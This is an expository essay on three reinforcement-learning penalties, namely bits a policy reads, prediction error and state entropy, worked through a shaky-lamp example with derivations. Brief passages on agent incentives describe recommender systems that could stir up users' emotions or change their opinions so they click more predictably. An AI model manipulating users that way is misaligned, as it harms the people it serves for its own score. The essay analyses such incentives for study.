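# Penalising the information a policy uses, its prediction error, or the entropy of the states it visits

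## The three penalties and the terms needed to compare them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, which is in some state at each step. The agent receives a complete or partial observation of that state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

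Designers often subtract a penalty from an agent's reward to shape how the agent earns it. Three such penalties are easy to confuse. The first grows with the information the policy takes from its observations, the second with the error of a model that predicts the next state, and the third with the spread of the states the agent visits. All three loosely push the agent towards simple, predictable or unsurprising behaviour, and people describe them that way. But an agent under one penalty can have good reason to leave part of the world alone when an agent under another would work hard to change it.

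Such differences matter because a policy partly determines which states occur. A program that sorts photographs gets the same photographs whatever answers it gives, but a driver who tailgates encounters different traffic situations from one who hangs back. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses this driving example. The visit distribution of a policy π, written d_π, is the frequency with which the policy brings about each state. An agent can therefore lower a penalty by responding differently to the states it encounters or by changing which states it encounters.

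### Entropy and its relatives

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A head from a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a head has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a tail has a surprise of 3.32 bits.

Entropy is average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

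The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the nine-in-ten coin 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin 0 bits. Witten (2018) explains in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* that entropy is the number of bits per symbol to which one can compress a long message. A record of 1,000 flips of the nine-in-ten coin fits into about 470 bits.

Conditional entropy is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y:

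H(X | Y) = H(X, Y) − H(Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and reports the result over a bad telephone line that reverses one report in ten. After the report, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain. Mutual information is the amount that went away:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

For the bad line, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

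The other two quantities compare a true distribution p with somebody's model q. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a forecaster who believes q while the world follows p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

A forecaster who takes the nine-in-ten coin for a fair one suffers 1 bit of surprise per flip, where a correct forecaster would suffer 0.47. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is the excess:

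D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Here the excess is 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the model is right, and it is not symmetric, because a forecaster who mistakes a fair coin for the nine-in-ten coin has an excess of 0.74 bits.

Mutual information equals the average divergence between one's belief about X after learning Y and one's belief before. The friend's report changes a 50:50 belief into a 90:10 belief, a divergence of 0.53 bits, which is why that figure has appeared twice. Reinforcement learning mostly uses mutual information as an average divergence.

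### The penalties

In one line each:

- Bits read: I(observations; actions), the information that the agent's actions carry about its observations.
- Prediction error: −log q(next state | past), the surprise of the next state under a model q that knows the past.
- State entropy: H(d_π), the entropy of the visit distribution, with the order of visits ignored.

A coefficient on each penalty sets how much reward each bit subtracts. If the coefficient is zero, the agent maximises reward alone.

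Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, write the bits-read objective as expected reward minus β·I(A; S), where A is the action and S is the state, which their agent observes in full. They compute the information as the average of log π(a | s) − log p(a), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. An agent that always calls "heads" reads 0 bits. An agent that calls the true face of a fair coin reads 1 bit, and one that calls the true face of the nine-in-ten coin reads only 0.47, because its usual answer is usually right. A more detailed photograph of the coin would not raise any of these figures. Eysenbach and colleagues give the similar example of a lane-keeping system, where the camera delivers millions of bits but steering needs only a few about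 the car's position in the lane. Their method, robust predictable control, counts bits at an internal code between observation and action, and leaves out information the agent could have predicted. Both versions average over the states the policy visits, so the agent can reduce the count by going to states where its usual action works.

Prediction error has two parts, and the definition of divergence separates them:

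average prediction error = H(next state | past) + D(truth‖model)

A better model reduces the divergence but not the conditional entropy. The long-run average of the conditional entropy is the entropy rate, which is the lowest prediction error any model can reach under the current policy. The agent can lower the entropy rate only by changing its policy. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) penalises the entropy rate itself.

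State entropy ignores the order in which states occur, so it can be high even when prediction error is low. If someone turns a coin over once a second, the next face is certain, so the entropy rate is zero. But the coin shows each face half the time, so its state entropy is one bit, the maximum for a coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use nearly the same example, two states that almost always alternate, to distinguish their penalty from the one in *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which trains agents to keep state entropy low.

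The opposite mismatch is impossible. Once the visit frequencies have settled, the next state has entropy H(d_π) if the past is ignored. Knowing the past cannot raise that entropy on average, so the entropy rate is at most the state entropy, and an agent that visits very few states is easy to predict. The number of bits read has no fixed place in this ordering. The agent that always calls "heads" reads nothing, whether the coin beside it is fair, two-headed or alternating predictably between heads and tails.

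### What "surprise" and "predictable" can mean

The word "surprise" causes much of the confusion. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) examines 18 mathematical definitions and reports no consensus on which is right. Some of them can move in opposite directions. Suppose an observer allows for the chance that the world has abruptly changed. For a given probability without a change, the more probable an event would be after one, the lower its Shannon surprise (minus the log of its overall probability) and the higher its "Bayes factor surprise" (the ratio of its probability after a change to its probability without one).

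Only three quantities are needed to compare the penalties. Each is minus the log of a probability, and they differ in where the probability comes from.

It may come from a prediction given the past. This is Shannon surprise as Modirshanechi and colleagues define it, and it is the same as prediction error. *Novelty or Surprise?* notes that such a number always depends on some context or model.

One measure of surprise uses the agent's own record of visits. Berseth and colleagues fit a distribution to the states the agent has met so far in the current episode and reward the agent for reaching states that are probable under that distribution. A state is surprising in this sense if the agent has seldom been there, even if it could easily have predicted the visit.

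Surprise may also be measured against fixed preferences, so that "surprising" means something close to "unwanted". The term is used this way in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it expects for itself. According to *Active inference* (2019), the agent seeks outcomes that match a target distribution, whereas a reinforcement learner seeks states with high value under a reward function.

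The example of a dark room shows how this last meaning differs from the others. A person who has sat in one for an hour can predict the next moment perfectly, and the record of that hour contains only darkness, so surprise is low by both measures. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) argue that the person is still in a highly surprising state, because people are equipped with prior beliefs that rule out starvation and sensory deprivation.

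Their formula scores a policy by minus the divergence between its likely outcomes and the preferred ones, which equals the entropy of the outcomes plus the average log-preference. If the agent likes both faces of a coin equally, the preference term is the same for every policy, so the entropy term decides and the best policy makes heads and tails equally likely. A state-entropy penalty would instead push the same agent towards a single face and keep it there, although both objectives are called surprise minimisation.

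"Surprise" is also often used to mean Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The usual example is a television screen full of white noise. Every frame is very improbable, but a viewer who has understood that it is noise learns nothing from the next one. None of the three penalties depends on belief change, so an agent that has to predict the noise is still penalised after the noise has stopped being informative.

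"Predictable" has a different ambiguity, since it may describe the agent or its surroundings. A thermostat keeps a room at a predictable temperature by switching the heater on and off at unpredictable times, depending on the weather. A wind-up toy in a crowd moves predictably through unpredictable surroundings. Jarne Ornia and colleagues want robots whose movements people can forecast, and they call an agent predictable if its next state is easy to predict from its past states. But a state usually includes the robot's surroundings too, so a robot may score well because it moves steadily or because little changes around it. Eysenbach and colleagues call a policy simple if its behaviour is predictable, and expect an agent that saves bits to prefer states with easily predictable dynamics. This links the agent's predictability to that of its surroundings, although the thermostat example shows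 that either can be predictable without the other.

### Four responses to an unpredictable feature

Suppose a delivery robot works near a road with erratic traffic. The traffic stays erratic under its passive dynamics, meaning how the world changes when the agent does not intervene. The robot can respond in four ways.

- Ignore it. The robot keeps to the pavement and steers the same way whatever the cars do.
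- Avoid it. The robot takes another route, where there are no cars.
- Regularise it. The robot sets the traffic lights to a fixed cycle, so that the cars still come and go but at times it can foresee.
- Stabilise it. The robot closes the road, and the traffic stops changing because there is none.

Regularising and stabilising change the traffic for everyone else on the road, while ignoring and avoiding leave it as it was, so it matters which penalty favours which response. Real cases can fall between these categories. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. The robot has acted on the world, but it has stabilised only the conditions that reach it, and the weather outside goes on as before.

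### When a penalty gives a reason to change the world

An agent has a reason to interfere with an unpredictable feature only if doing so would lower the penalty or let it gain reward that the penalty had kept it from obtaining.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formalise this condition. They draw a decision problem as a diagram of causes and effects, and check whether a path runs from the agent's decision, through the feature, to the agent's utility. If no such path exists, the agent has no incentive to control the feature, though it may still disturb the feature as a side effect. They apply the test to a system that recommends posts and receives utility from clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the path exists, and the system may gain by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues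 propose instead to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. They also define a response incentive, which a feature has when every optimal policy responds to it, so the agent would lose utility by ignoring it.

For the three penalties, utility is reward minus the penalty, and the condition gives different results for the same road. If the robot stays on the pavement, its actions do not depend on the cars, so the cars add nothing to its bits read and closing the road would save nothing. The traffic is outside the decision-relevant part of the state, which consists of the features on which the policy's action depends. If the robot has to cross the road, the traffic becomes decision-relevant. The robot must watch for cars, and closing the road would save the bits it uses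 to do so. Under a fixed allowance of bits, it could use them to read house numbers instead and deliver more parcels.

The penalties on prediction error and state entropy, by contrast, depend on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes the cars, closing the road lowers both penalties, even for the robot on the pavement, which has no other reason to affect the traffic. A fixed cycle of lights lowers prediction error but may leave state entropy unchanged. If the designer leaves the cars out of the state, and they affect nothing in it, neither penalty gives the robot a reason to interfere with them.

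The eventual reduction in the penalty also has to exceed any increase needed to achieve it. Berseth and colleagues note that the robot must pass through unfamiliar states while it builds the shelter, so a short-sighted agent might never start building. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, so they cannot settle such trade-offs.

A learner does not always act on an incentive that its objective contains. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender whose intended task is to predict well. It can improve its score by predicting better, which lowers the divergence term of average prediction error, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, which lowers the entropy term. Whether the system changes its users can depend on the learning algorithm and the training regime, and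 a change to either may make the system act on an incentive that previously had no effect on its behaviour.

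## One lamp, five situations, three different rankings

In this invented example, a lamp stands on a shaky workbench. At each step, there is a one in ten chance that a knock turns it on if it is off, or off if it is on. An agent can see the lamp, but its only direct control over it is a toggle. All the scores follow from the definitions of entropy and mutual information, so a reader can check them by hand.

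The lamp can be in any of five situations. The last three involve a lasting change to the lamp itself, and for now it does not matter who made the change.

- Left alone. The knocks go on and the agent ignores them.
- Toggled back. The agent checks the lamp at every step and toggles it whenever it is off.
- Clipped. A clip holds the lamp in one state, and no knock can move it.
- On a timer. A motor turns the lamp on at one step and off at the next, whatever the knocks do. The agent ignores it.
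- Coin-flip lamp. A replacement lamp comes on or goes off at random at each step, with equal odds and no memory. The agent ignores it too.

Two conventions are needed. The state at each step is the state the agent would see if it looked, after any knock and before any toggle. The prediction error is that of a perfect model, so it equals the entropy rate. In bits per step, the scores are:

| Situation | Bits read | Prediction error | State entropy |
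|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Toggled back | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On a timer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flip lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp that is left alone spends half its time in each state, because a knock is as likely to turn it on as off. Its state entropy is therefore 1 bit. If you know its present state, your uncertainty about the next one is the same as for the nine-in-ten coin, which is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. The entropy rate is the average of this figure over the states, weighted by how often each occurs, as *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (2017) explains. Both states have the same figure here, so the average is also 0.469 bits. If knocks turned the lamp off with probability 0.1 but on with probability 0.3, it would be on three quarters of the time, and the entropy rate would be 0.75 × 0.469 + 0.25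 × 0.881 = 0.572 bits.

An agent that ignores the lamp uses no information from it. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) calls the amount of information a policy uses "policy complexity". It is lowest when the agent acts the same way in every state and highest when it takes a different action in each state.

The agent that toggles the lamp back starts every step with the lamp on. At the next look it finds the lamp on nine times in ten, whatever happened earlier, so the state entropy and the prediction error are both 0.469 bits. The agent toggles exactly when the lamp is off, so its action reveals the state and carries the same 0.469 bits. Only the first of the two conventions above affects this row. If the designer recorded the state after the toggle, the lamp would always be on, and the prediction error and state entropy would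 be zero. The bits read would stay at 0.469, because the agent would still have to look to avoid turning off a lamp that was already on. It would not need to look if it had a button that set the lamp to "on" from either state.

The clipped lamp never changes, so it scores zero throughout. A model mispredicts the timer lamp at most once. James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2011), in *Anatomy of a Bit*, point out that a single observation of an alternating series reveals its phase, and so every later state. Averaged over an endless run, that one bit is zero bits per step. But the lamp is on half the time, so its state entropy is 1 bit. The coin-flip lamp's present state, by contrast, doesn't help predict the next.

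### Where the rankings differ

The clip comes first or ties for first in every column, but the rest of the order depends on the penalty. By bits read, the four situations without checking tie at zero, and toggling the lamp back ranks last. By prediction error, the timer ties with the clip for first, the lamp left alone ties with the lamp toggled back, and the coin-flip lamp ranks last. By state entropy, toggling back comes second, and the other three tie for last.

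Suppose an agent has no clip and no timer, and must choose between leaving the lamp alone and toggling it back. A state-entropy penalty favours toggling, which lowers the entropy by 0.531 bits a step. A bits penalty favours leaving the lamp alone, because looking uses 0.469 bits. A prediction-error penalty favours neither.

Prediction error ties the lamp left alone with the lamp toggled back, although the second looks better controlled. The two lamps differ only in what happens after a knock, and prediction error penalises surprise whether or not it affects later observations. James and colleagues divide the unpredictable part of an observation into a part that still matters for later observations and an "ephemeral" part that does not. By their definitions, the lamp left alone has 0.211 bits of the first kind and 0.258 of the second, because a knocked lamp stays knocked for a while. For the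 lamp toggled back, all 0.469 bits are ephemeral, because the agent undoes each knock before the next step.

### Why the timer scores zero and one

The gap between the last two columns has a simple formula. Write S for the state at one step and S′ for the state at the next. The definition of mutual information gives

I(S′; S) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

Two assumptions turn this into a statement about the penalties. If the process is stationary, meaning that the odds of each state do not drift over time, H(S′) is the state entropy. (For the timer, this means that the observer does not know in advance which phase it started in.) If the process is also Markov, meaning that the present state contains everything the past can tell about the next one, H(S′ | S) is the entropy rate. Therefore

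state entropy = entropy rate + I(S′; S)

This is a standard identity. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) gives it for a robot's sensor readings, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives it for the states an agent visits.

The last term is the part of each state that is predictable from the previous state. It is 0.531 bits for the lamp left alone and 1 bit for the timer. It is zero for the other three lamps, because the clipped lamp has no uncertainty to remove and the previous state doesn't help predict the other two. A state-entropy penalty therefore penalises both predictable and unpredictable change, while a prediction-error penalty penalises only unpredictable change. All the timer's change is predictable, so the state-entropy penalty counts the full bit and the prediction-error penalty counts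 none of it.

The Markov assumption matters when the next state depends on more than the present one. Suppose a second timer keeps the lamp on for two steps and then off for two. If you know only that the lamp is on, you can't tell whether this is the first "on" step or the second, so the next state is equally likely to be on or off. If you also remember the previous state, you can predict the next with certainty. James and colleagues prove a more general version of the identity, in which state entropy is the entropy rate plus the information the whole past provides about the present state. Under that version, the second timer has the same scores as the first. But if the agent's model uses only the present state, its prediction error is 1 bit a step, the same as for the coin-flip lamp, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to fit a clip to a lamp that was already predictable.

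Martius and colleagues train simulated robots to increase I(S′; S) in their sensor readings, whereas a state-entropy penalty penalises this term. They call it predictive information. It is high only when the readings vary a lot and each follows predictably from the last, so they expect such a robot to behave in varied ways without becoming random. Their simulated humanoid did develop a wide variety of movements. Of the five lamps, their objective would favour the timer, at 1 bit, and would give the clip zero. A prediction-error penalty ranks these two equally, so adding even a small reward for predictive information would favour the timer, while adding even a small state-entropy penalty would favour the clip.

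Jarne Ornia and colleagues published a version of the timer case with two states, A and B. From B the agent always moves to A. From A it nearly always moves to B, but with a tiny probability it stays. They observe that the trajectory then has almost no entropy, although the distribution of visited states has a lot. They give no figures, but suppose the agent stays at A one time in a hundred. It then spends 50.25% of its time there. The entropy of the next state is 0.081 bits from A and zero from B, so the entropy rate is 0.5025 × 0.081 = 0.04 bits. The state entropy is 1.00 bits to two decimals.

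The tiny chance of staying put is probably there because Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that no policy leads to a strictly periodic process, and perfect alternation is periodic. If an agent trained by the method of Berseth and colleagues watched the timer, its record of visits would settle at half on and half off. It would then lose 1 bit at every step, however well it could predict the next state.

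### A task that makes the lamp matter

So far the agent has had nothing to do. Suppose it now has two buttons, marked "on" and "off", and earns a reward of 1 whenever it presses the one that matches the lamp's state. The buttons have no effect on the lamp. To earn the full reward, the agent has to let its action depend on the lamp's state, so the bits penalty now applies.

How much it charges depends on how one counts. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, define a whole family of counts, which differ in how much of the past they take into account. At one end is the per-observation count, I(S; A), where A is the agent's action. At the other end is a count that charges only for what the current action reveals about the states beyond what the agent's earlier actions had already revealed:

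I(states so far; current action | earlier actions)

The sequence count is the average of this over steps. Tanaka and colleagues prove that for a policy acting on the latest state, accounting for more of the earlier actions never raises the count.

For a deterministic policy, both counts reduce to quantities that the other two penalties use. The derivation below uses only the definitions, but it does not come from a published source.

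1. Group together all the states in which the policy takes the same action. The group to which the current state belongs is the decision-relevant part of the state; call it D. Anyone who knows D knows the action, and anyone who knows the action knows D.
2. The per-observation count is I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S). A deterministic policy leaves no doubt about the action once the state is known, so the second term is zero and the count is H(A). By step 1 this equals H(D), the state entropy of the decision-relevant part.
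3. The sequence count at one step is H(A | earlier actions) − H(A | earlier actions, states so far). The second term is again zero. The first is the uncertainty about the current action given the earlier ones, which by step 1 is the uncertainty about D given its own past. Its long-run average is the entropy rate of the decision-relevant part.

A task from Lai and Gershman shows how the grouping lowers entropy. It has three states and three possible actions, and two of the states share the same rewarded action. If the states are equally common, the state entropy is 1.58 bits. But an agent that always takes the rewarded action doesn't need to tell those two states apart, so D has only two values, one twice as likely as the other, and its entropy is 0.92 bits.

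In the matching task, the lamp's whole state is decision-relevant, so the two counts simply reproduce the last two columns of the first table:

| Situation | Per-observation count | Sequence count |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1 | 0.469 |
| Toggled back | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Clipped | 0 | 0 |
| On a timer | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-flip lamp | 1 | 1 |

Matching the lamp and toggling it back takes no more bits than matching it alone, because the agent can use one look to decide both which button to press and whether to toggle. Under the per-observation count, toggling lowers the penalty by 0.531 bits a step because it makes the lamp's state less varied. The penalty therefore encourages toggling in this task, though it discouraged toggling when there was no task. Under the sequence count, toggling doesn't lower the penalty, because that count already excludes the predictable part of the lamp's behaviour.

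Eysenbach and colleagues describe that credit as a refund. Their agent pays for the bits in its internal code, but gets money back for those it had predicted from the previous step. With the lamp left alone, each look costs 1 bit at full price. If the lamp has stayed as it was, the refund is 0.848 bits. If a knock has moved it, the prediction was wrong and the agent pays an extra 2.32 bits. The average refund is 0.531 bits, which is exactly the mutual information between successive states. (The method in fact charges an upper bound on the count, so a poor model makes the bits dearer.)

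When the lamp alternates on a timer, an agent that remembers its last press needs no new information from the lamp, because it can simply press the other button each time. The per-observation count is still 1 bit, since it measures how closely actions match states, whether the agent looked at the lamp or kept time. People seem to benefit from regularity in a similar way. *Policy compression* (Lai, 2024) finds that people group actions into "chunks" when a task has a temporal pattern, and argues that acting on more context reduces the mental effort a policy requires without reducing reward.

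None of the counts measures the agent's influence on the world. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions carry a lot of information about where it is. But within either room it always does the same thing, so its choice of action makes almost no difference to what happens next. The agent at the buttons is an extreme case, because it reads up to a full bit at each step and has no effect on the lamp.

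The derivation assumes a deterministic policy. Tanaka and colleagues note that some deterministic policy is always among the best when bits aren't penalised, but that with a penalty the best policy generally includes some randomness and may depend on past actions. For the lamp left alone, we can calculate how random the best policy is from Lai and Gershman's formula for the best policy under a limit on bits. If the penalty is 0.32 units of reward per bit under the per-observation count, the best policy presses the wrong button about one time in ten and reads only about half a bit. If the penalty is 0.05, the best policy errs about once in a million presses, so the deterministic result is almost exact.

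Suppose we add ten more lamps to the bench, each knocked about independently, and leave the buttons wired to the first. The state entropy of the whole bench is now 11 bits and its entropy rate is 5.16 bits. The per-observation count is still 1 bit and the sequence count is still 0.469, because a policy that matches the first lamp can ignore the others. A prediction-error or state-entropy penalty on the whole bench therefore gives the agent a reason to clip all eleven lamps, while a bits penalty gives it a reason to clip only the first.

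### What the clip is worth

Without the matching task, an agent under a bits penalty has no reason to fit even that one clip, just as the delivery robot on the pavement had no reason to close the road. If fitting the clip takes any effort, the agent does better to leave it in the drawer.

With the task, and under the sequence count, the clip saves 0.469 bits at every later step. The value of such a saving depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Eysenbach and colleagues read this as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. With γ = 0.99 an episode lasts 100 steps on average, and the total saving is

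0.469 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.469 / 0.01 = 46.9 bits

The clip therefore saves the agent about 47 times the penalty for one bit. At a penalty of 0.05 per bit, that is 2.3 units of reward, which is more than the agent loses by missing two presses while it fits the clip, but less than it loses by missing three. Under the per-observation count, the clip saves a full bit a step. The total saving is then 100 times the penalty for one bit, or 5 units of reward, which equals the loss from five missed presses.

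Under each of the other two penalties, the clip has the same value whether or not there is a task, provided the designer has included the lamp in the state. That value is 47 times the penalty per bit with a prediction-error penalty and 100 times with a state-entropy penalty. These calculations and the derivation above were made for this example and have no published source.

Under a prediction-error penalty, or under the sequence count with the matching task, the timer reduces the penalty as much as the clip does, so an agent would either regularise the lamp with the timer or stabilise it with the clip, depending on which was easier to install. Under a state-entropy penalty, or under the per-observation count with the task, the timer doesn't reduce the penalty, so only the clip is worth installing.

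## Penalising the bits a policy reads

We can calculate the bits used by the agents at the lamp by listing the states and counting how often each occurs. This isn't possible for a robot whose neural network steers it from camera images, so methods that penalise bits rely on an estimate that a network can compute at every step. The choice of estimate changes what the agent is penalised for.

### From a limit on bits to an estimate

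Eysenbach and colleagues split the policy in two. An encoder φ(z | s) turns the current state s into a code z, with some random noise, and the rest of the policy picks an action from the code alone. Training maximises reward under a limit on the information that the codes carry about the states:

I(states; codes) ≤ C

Both sequences cover a whole episode, and C is the total allowed for that episode. Limiting the information the code carries about the state also limits the information the action carries about it, because the state can affect the action only through the code. In any chain of this kind, further processing cannot add information about the input. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) states this general rule, which is called the data-processing inequality.

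For a single observation, the mutual information is

I(S; Z) = E[log φ(z | s) − log p(z)]

where E is an average over the states the policy visits and the codes it draws. The encoder network supplies the first term. The trouble lies in p(z), the overall frequency of each code, which depends on every state the policy visits and shifts whenever the policy changes. The variational information bottleneck replaces p(z) with a simpler distribution m(z), called the prior. Adding and subtracting log p(z) shows the effect:

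E[log φ(z | s) − log m(z)] = E[log φ(z | s) − log p(z)] + E[log p(z) − log m(z)] = I(S; Z) + D(p‖m)

A divergence is never negative, so the estimate may be too high but never too low. For a code that copies the nine-in-ten coin, a 50:50 prior gives an estimate of 1 bit instead of 0.47. A better prior lowers the estimate without changing what the agent reads. Wu and Sims use a running average of the agent's recent actions as the prior. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) proves a similar split for a prior that depends on the current state and an encoder that also receives a goal. The average penalty is then the information the code carries about the goal, given the state, plus the mismatch between the prior and the average code in that state.

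Other estimators instead tend to underestimate the mutual information between state and code. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) used one of these in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, training a separate network to produce the estimate. When the penalty is based on an underestimate, an agent can use more information than it is penalised for.

### Fixed priors and predicted priors

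Earlier bottleneck methods in reinforcement learning compared every code with the same fixed prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They penalised each observation separately, and the penalty was an upper bound on the number of bits used per observation. Pacelli and Majumdar also penalise each step separately. Their code can carry information forward from the previous step, but the penalty covers everything the code contains about the present state, including what was carried forward.

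Robust predictable control uses a predicted prior, m(z' | z, a), where z and a are the present code and action and z' is the next code. This prior models how the codes change. Suppose a car's code records its position in the lane as one of 16 equally common bands. Under a fixed prior that matches these frequencies, the penalty is 4 bits per observation. If the last code and steering action leave only two equally likely bands, the penalty under a predicted prior is 1 bit. Over 100 steps, the total penalty is 400 bits under the fixed prior and 103 under the predicted prior, because the first observation has no earlier code or action to predict it from and its penalty is still 4 bits.

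The same algebra as before shows what the agent pays for at each step:

average cost = I(states so far; next code | earlier codes and actions) + D(true odds of the next code‖m)

The first term is the sequence count, applied to codes instead of actions. The second is the model's error, including anything the model misses because it looks back only one step.

This arrangement does not penalise memory. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), a study of agents with limits on both sensing and memory, points out that plentiful memory can make up for sensory input the agent did not attend to. When memory is scarce, it may be easier to extract the same information from observations repeatedly. A fixed prior suits an agent with scarce memory better, because remembering does not reduce its penalty.

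The per-step penalties in robust predictable control also leave out the agent's influence on later states, which the written limit includes. Suppose an agent draws its code by an internal coin flip, without looking at anything, and then steps left or right accordingly. With a 50:50 prior, its penalty is zero. But its next position reveals the code, so the mutual information between the sequences of states and codes is 1 bit. The published derivation equates the two quantities, which is correct only if codes do not influence later states. (This counterexample has no published source.) Control theorists avoid the problem with directed information, which sums over the steps the information each code carries about the states so far, given the earlier codes. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses the fact that ordinary mutual information is never smaller than directed information,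 and *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints* (2025) minimises directed information subject to limits on task cost.

### How robust predictable control trains an agent

The method turns the limit into a price by adding a term to the reward:

modified reward = r(s, a) + λ[log m(z' | z, a) − log φ(z' | s')]

Here s' is the next state and λ is the penalty per bit. Both logarithms refer to the same code, z'. (Some of the paper's other formulas pair the encoder's term for one step with the model's term for the next, which would compare two different codes.) The agent's penalty is close to zero if the model gave z' nearly the same probability as the encoder did, and large if the observation moved the code to a value the model had given low probability.

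Training adjusts four networks:

- The encoder takes the state and outputs a mean and a spread for each of 50 numbers, then draws the code at random from those distributions.
- The latent model takes the code and the action and predicts the distribution of the next code.
- The policy takes the code and picks an action.
- The critic takes the full state and the action and estimates the total modified reward to come.

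The agent stores its experience and repeatedly draws batches from it. For each batch, the algorithm computes the information cost, subtracts λ times that cost from the reward, and updates the critic. It then updates the encoder, model and policy together to raise the critic's estimate and lower the information cost. The critic can use the full state because the critic is needed only during training, and the information limit applies to the policy.

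The designer sets how many bits the agent may use on average, and the algorithm adjusts λ to keep the agent at that limit. λ starts at one millionth, so at first the penalty has almost no effect on learning. λ rises while the agent's average use is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Because this method trains all its parts on one objective, the policy learns to go where the model is accurate, and the encoder learns codes that the model can predict. The model still learns to fit whatever the policy does, as an ordinary predictive model would.

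### Why the penalty alone gives no reason to calm the world

The average cost can be split in another way, by separating the two logarithms. By definition, the average of −log m(z' | z, a) is the prediction error of the latent model, and the average of −log φ(z' | s') is the entropy of the encoder, meaning the noise it adds. So

average cost = prediction error for the next code − entropy of the encoder

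This resembles a prediction-error penalty with a correction, but the correction changes the incentive. Suppose a code is a single number, and the encoder and the model give it the same spread σ but means that differ by 1. The penalty is 1/(2σ² ln 2) bits, which is 0.72 bits when σ = 1 and 0.03 bits when σ = 5. The encoder can therefore reduce the penalty for an observation by blurring it, but this gives the policy less information.

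In the extreme case, the encoder ignores the observation and draws the next code from the model's own prediction. Then φ(z' | s') equals m(z' | z, a) in every state, and the penalty is zero, whether the agent is in a silent room or in front of a television showing white noise. An agent with no task can therefore minimise the penalty immediately, without avoiding, regularising or stabilising anything. Only a task gives the agent a reason to make the code depend on the world, and an unpredictable world can raise the penalty only if the code depends on it.

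Including the encoder's entropy also stops the agent from lowering the penalty by rescaling its codes. If the encoder shrank every code to a tenth of its size, the prediction error would fall by 3.32 bits per number, because the codes would lie closer together. The entropy would fall by the same amount, so the penalty would stay the same.

### When such an agent prefers predictable states

The decomposition shows that an agent that minimises bits incurs no penalty for an unpredictable feature it never has to react to, like the traffic beside the delivery robot's pavement. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they write that such an agent will prefer states whose dynamics are easy to predict.

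Suppose instead that an agent must choose between two corridors of equal length, each with two doors at the end. In the plain corridor, the left door is always open. In the other, the open door changes at random, and lights show which one it is. To pick the open door on the first try, the agent must read 1 bit in the lit corridor and none in the plain one. Choosing the plain corridor therefore avoids a penalty of λ per trip. If λ is 0.05 units of reward, the agent should accept a detour to the plain corridor that reduces its reward by 0.04, but not one that reduces it by 0.06. It might also take the lit corridor without reading the lights and try the wrong door half the time.

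So the preference exists only if the unpredictable feature is relevant to the agent's decisions, and it changes behaviour only if the reduction in penalty exceeds the reward given up. The preference also depends on the prior. If the open door alternated from trip to trip, it would add no penalty under a predicted prior and one bit under a fixed 50:50 prior, as the timer lamp did under the two counts. Because the penalty includes model error, an agent may also avoid a perfectly regular place that its latent model has not yet learned to predict.

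Experiments with mazes support this narrower version. In one by Tanaka and colleagues, Bob guides Alice to a goal by one of two paths. The short path passes several dead ends, so Bob has to know exactly where she is. The long path incurs a smaller information penalty because he needs only a rough idea of her position. When the penalty rate was low, the best policy sent her down the short path, and at ten times that rate it usually sent her down the long one. Even at the same rate, the choice also depended on how close the deadline was.

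*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) describes an agent that makes a similar switch. It reaches its target through a narrow door when the penalty per bit is low and takes a longer route around when the penalty is high. On the way to the door, it uses the most information at the entrance, where a small error matters most.

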